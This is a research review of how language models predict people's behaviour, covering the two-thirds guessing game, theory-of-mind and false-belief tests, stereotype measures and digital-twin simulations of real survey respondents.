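GPT-5.4 won only 8%, although it answered 95.6% of questions from an economics olympiad correctly and GPT-4.1 answered only 78.4% correctly. Being better at economics evidently does not make a model better at predicting people who have not studied it.

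### People's expectations of language models

People also form expectations from the label "AI". Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0 was 4.2% against other students and 15.3% against the two models.

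Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the language models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Cooperation does not increase the total prize in this game, so this expectation seems to come from an idea of what AI is like.

Both expectations were wrong. The two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had each chosen 50. The mistake didn't make the students lose, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who both guess 50. Against four such opponents, a guess of 0 would have lost.

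The size of the effect is uncertain because every student played against people before playing against the models, and may have lowered their guess because they had thought about the game for longer. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which this was most likely, the difference fell from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Learning from repeated play

A prior based on a label does less harm if a model revises it after seeing what the opponents do. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that earlier models' first guesses in a beauty contest showed less reasoning than people's, but over repeated rounds their guesses moved towards 0 much as people's did.

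*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found much less change in a different game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from contributions but each individual does better by keeping everything. People typically contribute about half at first and then gradually give less. Contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed level or rose, whatever the model's size.

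The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, which suggests that they recognised the general kind of situation. But they did not cut their contributions in a known final round, when there was no later cooperation to protect. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the category of game and then keep to it.

However, steady contributions do not prove that beliefs are fixed. People give less over time partly because they see others giving less. In a group of copies of the same model, nobody may start giving less, so the players have little reason to change their expectations. A stronger test would put a model among players whose behaviour clearly contradicts its first expectation.

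*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) came closer to this by separating models' beliefs from their actions. The models, which included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, played repeated games with two possible actions per player. In some games, the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from past rounds. The researchers trained simple statistical formulas to estimate that probability from the numbers inside the model just before it acted.

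These internal estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. But the models gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and over longer games their updates drifted away from Bayes' rule. In about 95% of games, the model also earned less than it would have by acting optimally on its internal estimates.

A language model may therefore fail to learn enough from its opponent's moves, or it may learn something and then act as if it had not. Showing the model a longer record addresses only a lack of observations. Sobotka and colleagues also tried putting the model's internal estimates into the prompt, but this did not consistently improve the results.

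### When the label may be false

The prompts in Kim's and Alekseenko's experiments presented the opponents' identity as a fact. On the internet, an AI agent often has no evidence of another agent's identity except that agent's own statement. Even a true claim to be human can mislead, because the person may ask a language model what to play. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, sorts models' explanations by whom the models believe they are playing. Its categories include a human who might be using an AI, another model that could be a copy, and an opponent of unknown identity.

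How much a stated identity reveals depends on who else would state it. Suppose a website has 700 human players and 300 AI players, and all the humans say they are human. If half of the AIs also say they are human, then 150 of the 850 players who say so are AIs, or 18%. If all the AIs say so, the share is 30%, the same as for the whole site, so the statement doesn't help distinguish humans from AIs.

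In the two-thirds game, a model that doesn't know whether its opponents are people or AIs can lose either way if it compromises. Suppose it thinks its nine opponents are equally likely to be people who guess 37 on average or AIs that all guess 0. The expected average is 18.5, so the model guesses two-thirds of that, about 12. If the opponents are people, the target is then about 23, and anyone who guesses between 13 and 33 beats the model. If they are AIs, the target is 0.8 and all nine beat it. The model would do better to commit to one possibility, the more likely one if they differ, and guess about 24 for people or 0 for AIs. The drone that was unsure where a person would walk could leave more room in every direction, but this game has no equally safe response.

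A player can also gain from a false label. If nine players guess 20 because they believe they are playing only against people, an AI that has passed itself off as a person can guess 13. The target is then 12.9, and the AI wins. Over several rounds, the others could notice that this player's guesses are unusually good and stop trusting the label, but only if they treat the label as a claim to check against the player's behaviour.

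## What theory-of-mind tests show about predicting a particular person

A system with theory of mind should depend less on type labels, because it can work out what a person knows and wants. Psychologists often test for this ability with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person being tested must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it.

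The correct answer in the Sally-Anne test depends only on what Sally saw. Almost anyone who left a marble in a basket and didn't see it moved would look for it there, so a good prediction about people in Sally's position is also a good one about her. A language model can therefore pass the test without representing her as an individual.

Suppose Anne has played this trick every day for a month, and Sally has found the marble in the box each time. Sally will probably go straight to the box. Another child, Tom, has seen the trick just as often but still checks the basket first out of habit. To predict what each child will do, a model needs information about their histories as well as what they saw today.

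### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Language models now solve the classic theory-of-mind task, but the 2024 generation often failed when researchers changed the story. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, cite an experiment that searched for difficult variants, on which GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. Adults also fail some altered versions, so mistakes alone do not show that a model solves the task differently from people.

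Sahin and colleagues looked inside the model Qwen2.5-14B to see how it gets the answer. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, she sees the move before she leaves. They also wrote versions that don't involve beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In another, a short Python program either copies a list, so the copy stays the same when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name, so the change appears under both names.

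The model has 1,920 attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. For each head, the researchers ran the model on one story, saved the head's output, and inserted it while the model processed the matching story. If this shifted the answer, the head carried relevant information.

Attention heads in layers 29 to 35 signalled whether a belief was out of date, and much the same heads did so for photographs and code. A largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. Across all the heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code.

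The researchers then calculated how the first group's activity changed when a photograph was out of date, and added that change while the model read a story about a belief. This shifted the model's answer slightly more than the change calculated from belief stories did. The change calculated from code had 75% of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The change calculated from belief stories had 68% of the full effect on questions about photographs and 36% on questions about code.

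Qwen therefore seems to answer the Sally question partly by checking whether a stored record still matches the world, and the record need not belong to a mind. People may do this differently, since one region of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. The study used only simple stories and two older models, Qwen and Gemma 2 27B, and it ran only some of the analyses on Gemma. Sahin and colleagues caution that the models may also have circuits specific to beliefs.

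Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that small models trained by trial and error became accurate on theory-of-mind benchmarks while their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful. Models trained on correct answers instead often did as well or better.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They tested 48 open models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Scores on the two correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. They take these results, along with experiments on the models' internal activity, as suggestive evidence that models reuse representations of mental states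 across tasks. This is compatible with the findings about Qwen, because a model can use the same mechanism for many social tasks without keeping track of how one person differs from another.

### A partner who always plays rock

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they test only whether a model can predict what someone will do. They call this *literal* theory of mind, and they call the ability to respond well to that particular partner *functional* theory of mind. Tests for humans can assume that someone with the first ability has the second, because people who can predict a partner usually use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues show that tests for language models can't make this assumption.

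The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. A model facing constant rock should soon switch to paper. The table shows how often each player predicted the partner's move correctly, how far its score per round fell short of perfect play, and how far it would have fallen short if it had acted on its own predictions.

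| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who chooses at random loses one point per round compared with perfect play. Llama 2 70B did hardly better than that, although it predicted the opponent's move almost every time. Random play is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, and the model kept to it after the opponent had become completely predictable. Evidence about this opponent had changed the model's predictions but not its behaviour. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between models' internal estimates of an opponent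 and their actions.

Telling a model its partner's next move helped only partly. Llama 3 70B lost 0.44 points per round when asked for its move in a plain question, and 0.24 when the prompt included the move its partner was about to make. Adding an instruction to maximise its reward reduced the loss to 0.15, which was still more than the simple program lost, even though that program had to learn everything from experience.

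By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a model trained to reason at length, played very well but predicted its partner badly when asked. Its results were mixed against partners who responded to its moves. Against such partners, it lost 0.91 points per round in rock-paper-scissors, although it beat the simple program in a game about coordinating on one of two options. A model that can exploit a fixed habit may therefore still fail to adapt to a partner who reacts.

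Riemer and colleagues answer several objections to their position:

- An AI should play the strategy that game theory recommends, because no opponent can exploit it. They accept this for a closed system of ideal AI players, but point out that language models mostly deal with people and imperfect agents. They also concede that people would not want an adversary's AI to adapt to them too well.
- Prediction is enough when an AI only advises a person who makes the decision. They agree that such uses exist, but argue that a good prediction score is a poor reason to let the AI act for itself.
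- Training would solve the problem. They agree that it would in these games, but most services do not retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt during the conversation.
- "Broken" is too strong a word for benchmarks that merely leave something out. They defend it on the grounds that a misleading score could be dangerous when a model has the power to act.

The objection about advice is partly right, because a model can predict a person's behaviour for another system that decides what to do. A literal test measures the right thing for that purpose, and "incomplete" describes such benchmarks better than "broken". But DeepSeek's result shows that a prediction score can also make a model look worse at dealing with a partner than it is.

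### A newer model that tracks who knows what

The models in those experiments date from 2023 to early 2025. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on a new coordination game. One was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model from 2026. In the game, two players each have a profession and see the same four words. They have to choose the same word without communicating.

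Suppose one player is a baker and the other a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "recipe" and "house". The best choice depends on what the players know:

- If each knows the other's profession, they should both choose "recipe", which has some connection with both.
- If the baker knows that the other player is a chemist, but the chemist knows nothing about the baker, they should both choose "molecule".
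- If neither knows the other's profession, they should both choose "house", because it has nothing to do with either job.

The players always know who has been told what. Each model played 90 games, covering ten scenarios, the three states of knowledge and three styles of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models did so in about 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

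All the models did worst when neither player knew the other's profession. Most succeeded 10% to 30% of the time when the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge. Without that instruction, most almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. The models usually went wrong by choosing a word connected with their own profession, as if their partner knew about it too.

Gemini's results show that weaknesses in older or smaller models do not necessarily apply to newer ones. But the game gives players only a type label and a state of knowledge. The right choice would be the same for any chemist, and the players have no shared history to learn from.

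### Characters with personalities

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing predictions about individuals because its characters have personalities. Two copies of Llama 3 70B role-played conversations, each with a goal and five traits, such as "agreeable" or "disagreeable", that the other copy could not see. Before speaking, each copy wrote down a private thought, such as what its character wanted or believed the other character felt.

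The researchers removed these thoughts from the conversations and turned them into about 5,400 multiple-choice questions. The model reads what the characters said and picks which of four thoughts one of them had at a given moment. People scored 87.3%. Llama 3.1 70B did best of the nine models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, with 77.9%. It may have had an advantage because a closely related model wrote the conversations.

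Models tended to do worse on characters who were unconscientious, introverted, disagreeable or neurotic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about characters' own mental states, for two of the models and a simple rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the question.

| Characters compared | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | Word-matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
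| Conscientious / unconscientious | 83.3 / 80.8 | 78.7 / 75.5 | 37.9 / 36.3 |
| Extraverted / introverted | 84.1 / 81.0 | 78.8 / 76.5 | 37.7 / 37.1 |
| Agreeable / disagreeable | 85.0 / 80.4 | 79.3 / 76.3 | 38.8 / 36.2 |
| Emotionally stable / neurotic | 82.7 / 81.3 | 78.1 / 75.5 | 37.9 / 34.7 |

The gaps are small, and they do not show that the models misunderstand these personalities. The word-matching rule has no understanding of personality, yet it also scores lower on the same characters, so some of the questions may be harder. Shinoda and colleagues do not report human scores for each trait, which would help settle this.

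The wrong options also limit what the test can reveal, because they are all thoughts that the same character had at other moments in the conversation. Knowing that a character is disagreeable therefore helps little in choosing among the four options. The model mainly has to work out which thought fits the moment.

The test characters may be stereotypes. A language model wrote each character's thoughts after receiving a label such as "neurotic", and the neurotic characters often described themselves as "worried". A real person with the same trait might think something quite different. A model that does well may be good at recognising how another model portrays a type of person.

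### Stereotypes without individuals

In *MIST*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat stereotyping as a failure of theory of mind, in which a model uses a group's traits instead of evidence about the person. They tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025, using indirect tasks because models often refuse to answer direct questions about social groups.

In one task, the model received two words or names standing for different groups, such as "Ethan" for Americans and "Kwame" for Africans, and had to divide five favourable and five unfavourable adjectives between them. The score is the share of Ethan's adjectives that are favourable, plus the share of Kwame's that are unfavourable, minus 1. If Ethan gets four favourable adjectives and one unfavourable, and Kwame gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model gave every favourable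 adjective to the group the researchers considered advantaged.

The average scores for sociability ranged from 0.18 to 0.42. Seven of the eight models had a statistically clear bias, and the eighth, DeepSeek-V3, gave only 17 valid answers out of 1,500. According to the paper's text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception with a score near zero, but in the paper's table Claude's score is 0.415, the highest of all. Some of the "unfavourable" adjectives for sociability, such as "independent" and "quiet", are not clearly insults.

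For competence, the averages were much closer to zero, from −0.25 to 0.10, but the models often gave nearly all the good adjectives to one side, and which side they favoured varied between trials. For most models, scores on single trials had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, so many trials must have been near one extreme or the other. Averaging across race, gender, age and health can also hide opposite biases towards different groups.

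In the other task, the model thought of a group, described an ordinary object such as a chair, and then labelled the description "comedy" or "tragedy". GPT-4 Turbo chose tragedy 54.7% of the time after thinking of a disadvantaged group and 46.5% after an advantaged one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose comedy 77.7% of the time for advantaged groups and 78.0% for disadvantaged ones, so the first figure, which Li and colleagues cite as evidence that the model favoured advantaged groups, does not show favouritism.

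Both tasks measure associations that could affect a category-based prior, but neither requires the model to predict what a person thinks or will do. A test of whether the model would keep relying on the stereotype also has to include evidence about the individual that contradicts it.

### From one choice to the next

To predict a person's behaviour, a model usually has to infer what the person wants from what they did before, then use this to predict what they will do next. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether these two steps are consistent with each other, but only in a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

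In Muchovej and colleagues' main scenario, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. They told GPT-4o what Jason liked, what he believed was in each container and what was really there, then asked it to predict which one he would open. They tried all 243 combinations of these conditions. GPT-4o's predictions matched a model of rational human behaviour better than they matched simpler rules, such as always choosing the nearer container.

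They then moved the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking and film genres replace fruit, but the logic is identical, so a model that understands how beliefs and desires lead to actions should give equivalent answers in both settings. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers in the two settings matched, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

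| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The person's action | 0.48 |
| Their beliefs, given their action and desires | 0.78 |
| Their desires, given their action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Both beliefs and desires, given their action | 0.39 |

The low figure for desires matters most for predicting individuals. In the false-belief task, anyone who saw the same events should have the same belief, but people in the same situation can want different things. A model that cannot reliably infer desires will have trouble learning how one person differs from another.

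The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent within each setting. Suppose Jason believes the box contains only apples, and he walks across the room to the basket. GPT-4o might infer that he dislikes apples. If the researchers then tell it that Jason dislikes apples, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. The two answers should agree even if the inference was wrong. GPT-4o's answers did not reliably agree in either setting.

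Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states. An imperfect score would not by itself justify such a strong conclusion, and the study does not measure how consistent people are on the same questions. The researchers expect other models to have similar problems, but they did not test any. Results from a 2024 model are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

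### A test with an atypical person

At a workshop in January 2026, the Oxford psychologist Geoff Bird argued that the core of theory of mind is generalising an individual's traits from one context to another. By his standard, the false-belief task omits this core, because Sally has no traits and appears in only one situation. The workshop's proceedings (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*) also include a paper on *SUITE*, a method for testing individualised theory of mind on a larger scale.

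None of the experiments described above has a model predict the next action of a person who has repeatedly acted against a stereotype of their group. Such an experiment could use real people who have each made many choices in several kinds of situation. Researchers would give the model a person's type label, their past choices, both, or neither, and have it predict that person's choice in a new situation. Varying the number of past choices would show how quickly the model shifts from relying on the category to relying on what the person has done.

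The actuaries' weighting rule can be used to score the answers. Suppose librarians accept 20% of party invitations, but one librarian has accepted all of the last five. If data on many librarians show that k is 2, the prediction for the next invitation should be 5/7 × 100% + 2/7 × 20%, or about 77%. A model that predicts 30% is clearly showing false uniformity, because it has given the librarian's own record a weight of one-eighth instead of five-sevenths. That weight corresponds to a k of 35.

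The experimenters could also keep the record the same and change the label. Suppose nightclub promoters accept 90% of invitations and k is also 2 for them. After 20 identical choices, the label should have a weight of only 2/22, so changing it from "librarian" to "promoter" should move the prediction by about 6 percentage points. A much larger change would show that the model was still relying on the stereotype. The test should also require the model to act on its prediction, for example by deciding whether to reserve a place for the librarian, because a correct prediction does not guarantee a suitable action.

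Neurodivergent people would be an important group to include in tests of how well AI systems predict particular people. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used the Sally-Anne story to test whether autistic children have a theory of mind. Their study tested how well autistic children predict others, so a language model's high score on the Sally-Anne task does not show whether the model can predict an autistic person.

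The same design would work here, with one group of predictions based on the word "autistic", another on the person's own past choices, and a third on both. If the predictions based on both were worse than those based on past choices alone, the model would be relying on a stereotype of autism. The participants should supply the correct answers, by making the choices or explaining what they were thinking. If researchers who are not autistic wrote the answers, a model could score well by reproducing the researchers' misunderstandings.

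## Language models that simulate real survey respondents

Surveys let researchers directly compare predictions based on a type label with predictions based on individual evidence. Researchers have a language model answer questions as a particular real person would, then check its answers against the ones that person gave. They can tell the model nothing about the person, give it only the person's age, sex, race and politics, or give it hundreds of the person's earlier answers. Researchers often call a model that imitates one real person a *digital twin*.

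Companies already sell digital twins as a substitute for questioning customers and voters. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that market research firms hold the kind of data needed to build them, and that other companies collect it through loyalty programmes and repeated surveys. The commercial question is whether a long record of someone's answers predicts the next one better than a few demographic facts do.

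### Five hundred answers and a small gain

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this on members of a US panel who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including whether they would share a particular news article and how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's digital twin, then answered the same questions.

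| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one-sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833.

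The full record raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The twins with full records beat random answers by 0.119, and 88% of that gain required no information about the person. Demographics contributed another 10%, and the rest of the record added 2%.

The full record made more difference to the correlation, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people. It accounted for 0.052 of the 0.197 correlation, or about a quarter. (The correlation with no information is above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions.) But a correlation of 0.197 is still low, because it means the twins' answers explained only about 4% of the variation between people.

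### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

Suppose four people with the same demographics rate their trust in a hiring algorithm from 1 to 7. One set of simulated twins is given only the demographics and produces the same answer for all four people. The other set is given each person's full record.

| Person | Real answer | Twin with demographics | Twin with full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 |
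| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Dev | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Average error | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | | Counted as 0 | 0.99 |

The twins with full records rank the four people correctly by trust but overestimate it for everyone. The twins with demographics give answers in the middle of the scale, which don't distinguish between the four people but are never very far off. Both sets of twins have the same average error.

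Something similar happened with one of the real outcomes, a rating of how much people felt they lacked control. The full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The right measure depends on the decision. A company that wants to invite the people most open to a new product only needs to rank them correctly. A service that decides for Ana whether an algorithm may screen her job application needs her actual answer, 2, because a twin that answers 4 could lead it to the wrong decision.

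### How the twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues identify five systematic distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer of a twin with a full record was on average 0.175 away from the model's default answer, which it gave with no information, but 0.252 away from the real person's answer. Peng and colleagues compare the default answer to a Bayesian prior that keeps too much influence after the model has read the record.

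Pulling forecasts towards the average can make them more accurate, as Efron and Morris's baseball forecasts showed. If forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is a fifth of the outcome's. But the baseball forecasts moved towards the players' actual average, while the twins' answers stay close to the model's estimate of a typical answer. The twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues say is about as accurate as asking ten people.

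The second distortion is stereotyping. A twin given a person's full record was much closer to a twin given only that person's demographics than to the person. The distance between the two twins was only 0.132.

This comparison is slightly biased against the twins. The full record includes the demographics, so the two twins should be somewhat similar. They also share the tendencies of the model that produced them, while a person's answer contains chance variation that no model could predict. A fairer test would use only answers that the person gives consistently.

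The third distortion is that the twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, people with strong political views, and people whose religious attendance was unusually high or low.

The other two distortions affect the content of the answers. The twins trusted other people more and viewed technology more favourably than their human counterparts did. They were also too rational and well informed, much like the people that models portray in games and gambles.

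### Interviews with 1,052 people

The November 2026 revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

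Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each person using different kinds of information. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150. The last column of the table places each method on a scale where 0% is the score for predicting the most common answer for everyone and 100% is people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

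| Method | Correct answers | Progress towards people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, demographics | 62.2% | 14% |
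| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predictions based on demographics were hardly better than predictions that ignored the differences between people. Predictions based on people's descriptions of themselves were no better, so information about an individual helps only if it is relevant to the question.

The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. It learned from this training how people in general answer each question, and it also had the individual's interviews and surveys. It scored lower without both, reaching 69.0% with the interviews and surveys but no training, and 62.2% with training but only demographics.

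Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping by comparing each simulation's answers with the person's and with the demographic simulation's. A positive number in the table means the simulation agreed more often with the person.

| Information given | All answers (points) | Answers the person gave both times (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written paragraph | −16 | −12.1 |
| Other survey answers | −2 | +1.5 |
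| Interview | −3 | +1.5 |
| Interview and survey answers | +4 | +7.6 |

The simulations look less stereotyped when the test leaves out answers that people changed. Some of the apparent stereotyping therefore comes from people answering inconsistently, and this probably affects Peng and colleagues' comparison too. Inconsistent answers can't explain the result for the self-written paragraphs, which remains strongly negative.

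Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and two others have a stake in Simile or a similar company. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed but revised the paper afterwards. They preregistered their main measures, but not the survey-based, combined or fine-tuned simulations or the tests for distortion. Other researchers can apply for access to the survey answers but not to the interviews.

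### People's own consistency as a limit

People don't always give the same answer twice, so no model can be expected to predict every answer. To account for this, researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency. The simulations with interviews and surveys scored 92% on this measure (72.8/79.5).

Such percentages are less impressive than they sound, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% by the same measure, and predicting from demographics scores 76%. An earlier test of twins from the panel that Peng and colleagues used reported 88%, but it did not compare them with twins given only demographics. Peng and colleagues made that comparison on new questions and found that the full record hardly improved accuracy.

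In principle, predicting a person's usual answer can be more accurate than repeating their earlier answer, so people's consistency isn't a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy either. Suppose someone is undecided about a yes-or-no question and would answer "yes" 80% of the time. Two of their answers, given independently, would agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always predicts "yes" would be right 80% of the time.

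The figure also depends on the time between the two sets of answers. On 108 of 131 questions, participants were more consistent over two weeks than the usual reliability estimates would suggest, but those estimates come from people who answered two years apart. The limit on accuracy would be lower for a prediction of someone's views in two years' time.

Differences in consistency also help explain why simulations are worse for some groups. When simulations used only demographics, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education. Interviews and surveys reduced this gap to 2.7 points, while people's own consistency differed by 3.5 points. People who had not finished high school were the hardest to predict, and their answers changed the most. But they made up only 2.3% of the sample, or about 24 people, so there is little evidence about them.

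More information about individuals did not narrow every gap, and the difference by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Political moderates were among the people the interview-based simulations predicted worst, but Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for moderates. Which groups a simulation predicts badly therefore depends partly on the questions and the data, so a developer can't assume they will be the same in a new application.

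### Why the two studies disagree

The studies score answers differently. Peng and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, which rewards safe answers in the middle of the scale and limits how much personal information can improve the score. Park and colleagues count only exact matches on the attitude survey.

The correlations also compare different things. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and check whether the twins of people with higher answers also give higher answers. For personality, Park and colleagues' main figure shows a correlation calculated within each person, which measures how well the simulation predicts which of that person's five traits are high and which are low. This correlation was 0.73 for simulations based on demographics and 0.86 for those based on interviews and surveys. But a simulation can do fairly well on this measure without telling people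 apart, because most people tend to score higher on the same traits.

Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across people, which are closer to Peng and colleagues' measure. The table lists these correlations for the interview-based simulations.

| What the simulation predicted | Correlation across people | People's own correlation after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, yes-or-no questions | 0.65 | 0.88 |
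| Attitudes, questions with ordered answers | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Personality traits | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Choices in economic games | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The method used for the two attitude rows tends to give somewhat higher figures than an ordinary correlation, but the gap between 0.57 and Peng and colleagues' 0.197 is too large for that alone to explain. The same model that did well on attitudes did very badly on the economic choices in the last row, using the same interviews with the same people. This suggests that accuracy depends most on how closely the personal information relates to the answer.

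The interviews and many of the survey questions covered work, family, politics and religion. Even after the researchers removed overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues' participants had answered questions about personality, logic puzzles and prices, and those answers reveal much less about whether they would share a particular news article.

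Peng and colleagues tested how well their data could predict answers to new questions by training a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' full records and their answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The language-model twins' correlation of 0.197 was not far below this, even though they were given no one's answers to the new questions.

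Adding more information of the same kind may not help much. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that twins predicted personality nearly as well from the most relevant parts of a person's record as from all of it. On tests of judgement and reasoning, the twins were about 70% accurate overall, but most correlations across people were below 0.30.

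The studies also used different language models. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer and might do better. Peng and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could test this.

### Why the economic choices did not improve

In the economic games, participants decided how much money to give away, entrust to a partner or put into a shared pot, and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the language model's predictions had an average error of 0.27 when it was given demographics and 0.29 when it was given interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

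In the shared-pot and trust games, the simulations stayed close to the model's default even with interviews and surveys. With no information about the person, the model put 50% of its money into the shared pot. With interviews and surveys it put in 56%, while people put in 74%. In the trust game, the figures were 50%, 52% and 68%. Personal information helped more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. There, 98% of the demographic simulations cooperated, compared with 70% of those with interviews and surveys and 64% of people.

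Personal information did improve the order slightly. The correlation across people within each game rose from 0.04 with demographics to 0.11 with interviews and surveys. The pattern matches the example with Ana and Ben but is much weaker.

The fine-tuned model reduced the average error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A developer who looked only at the error would choose it as the best predictor of individuals, although it hardly distinguishes between them.

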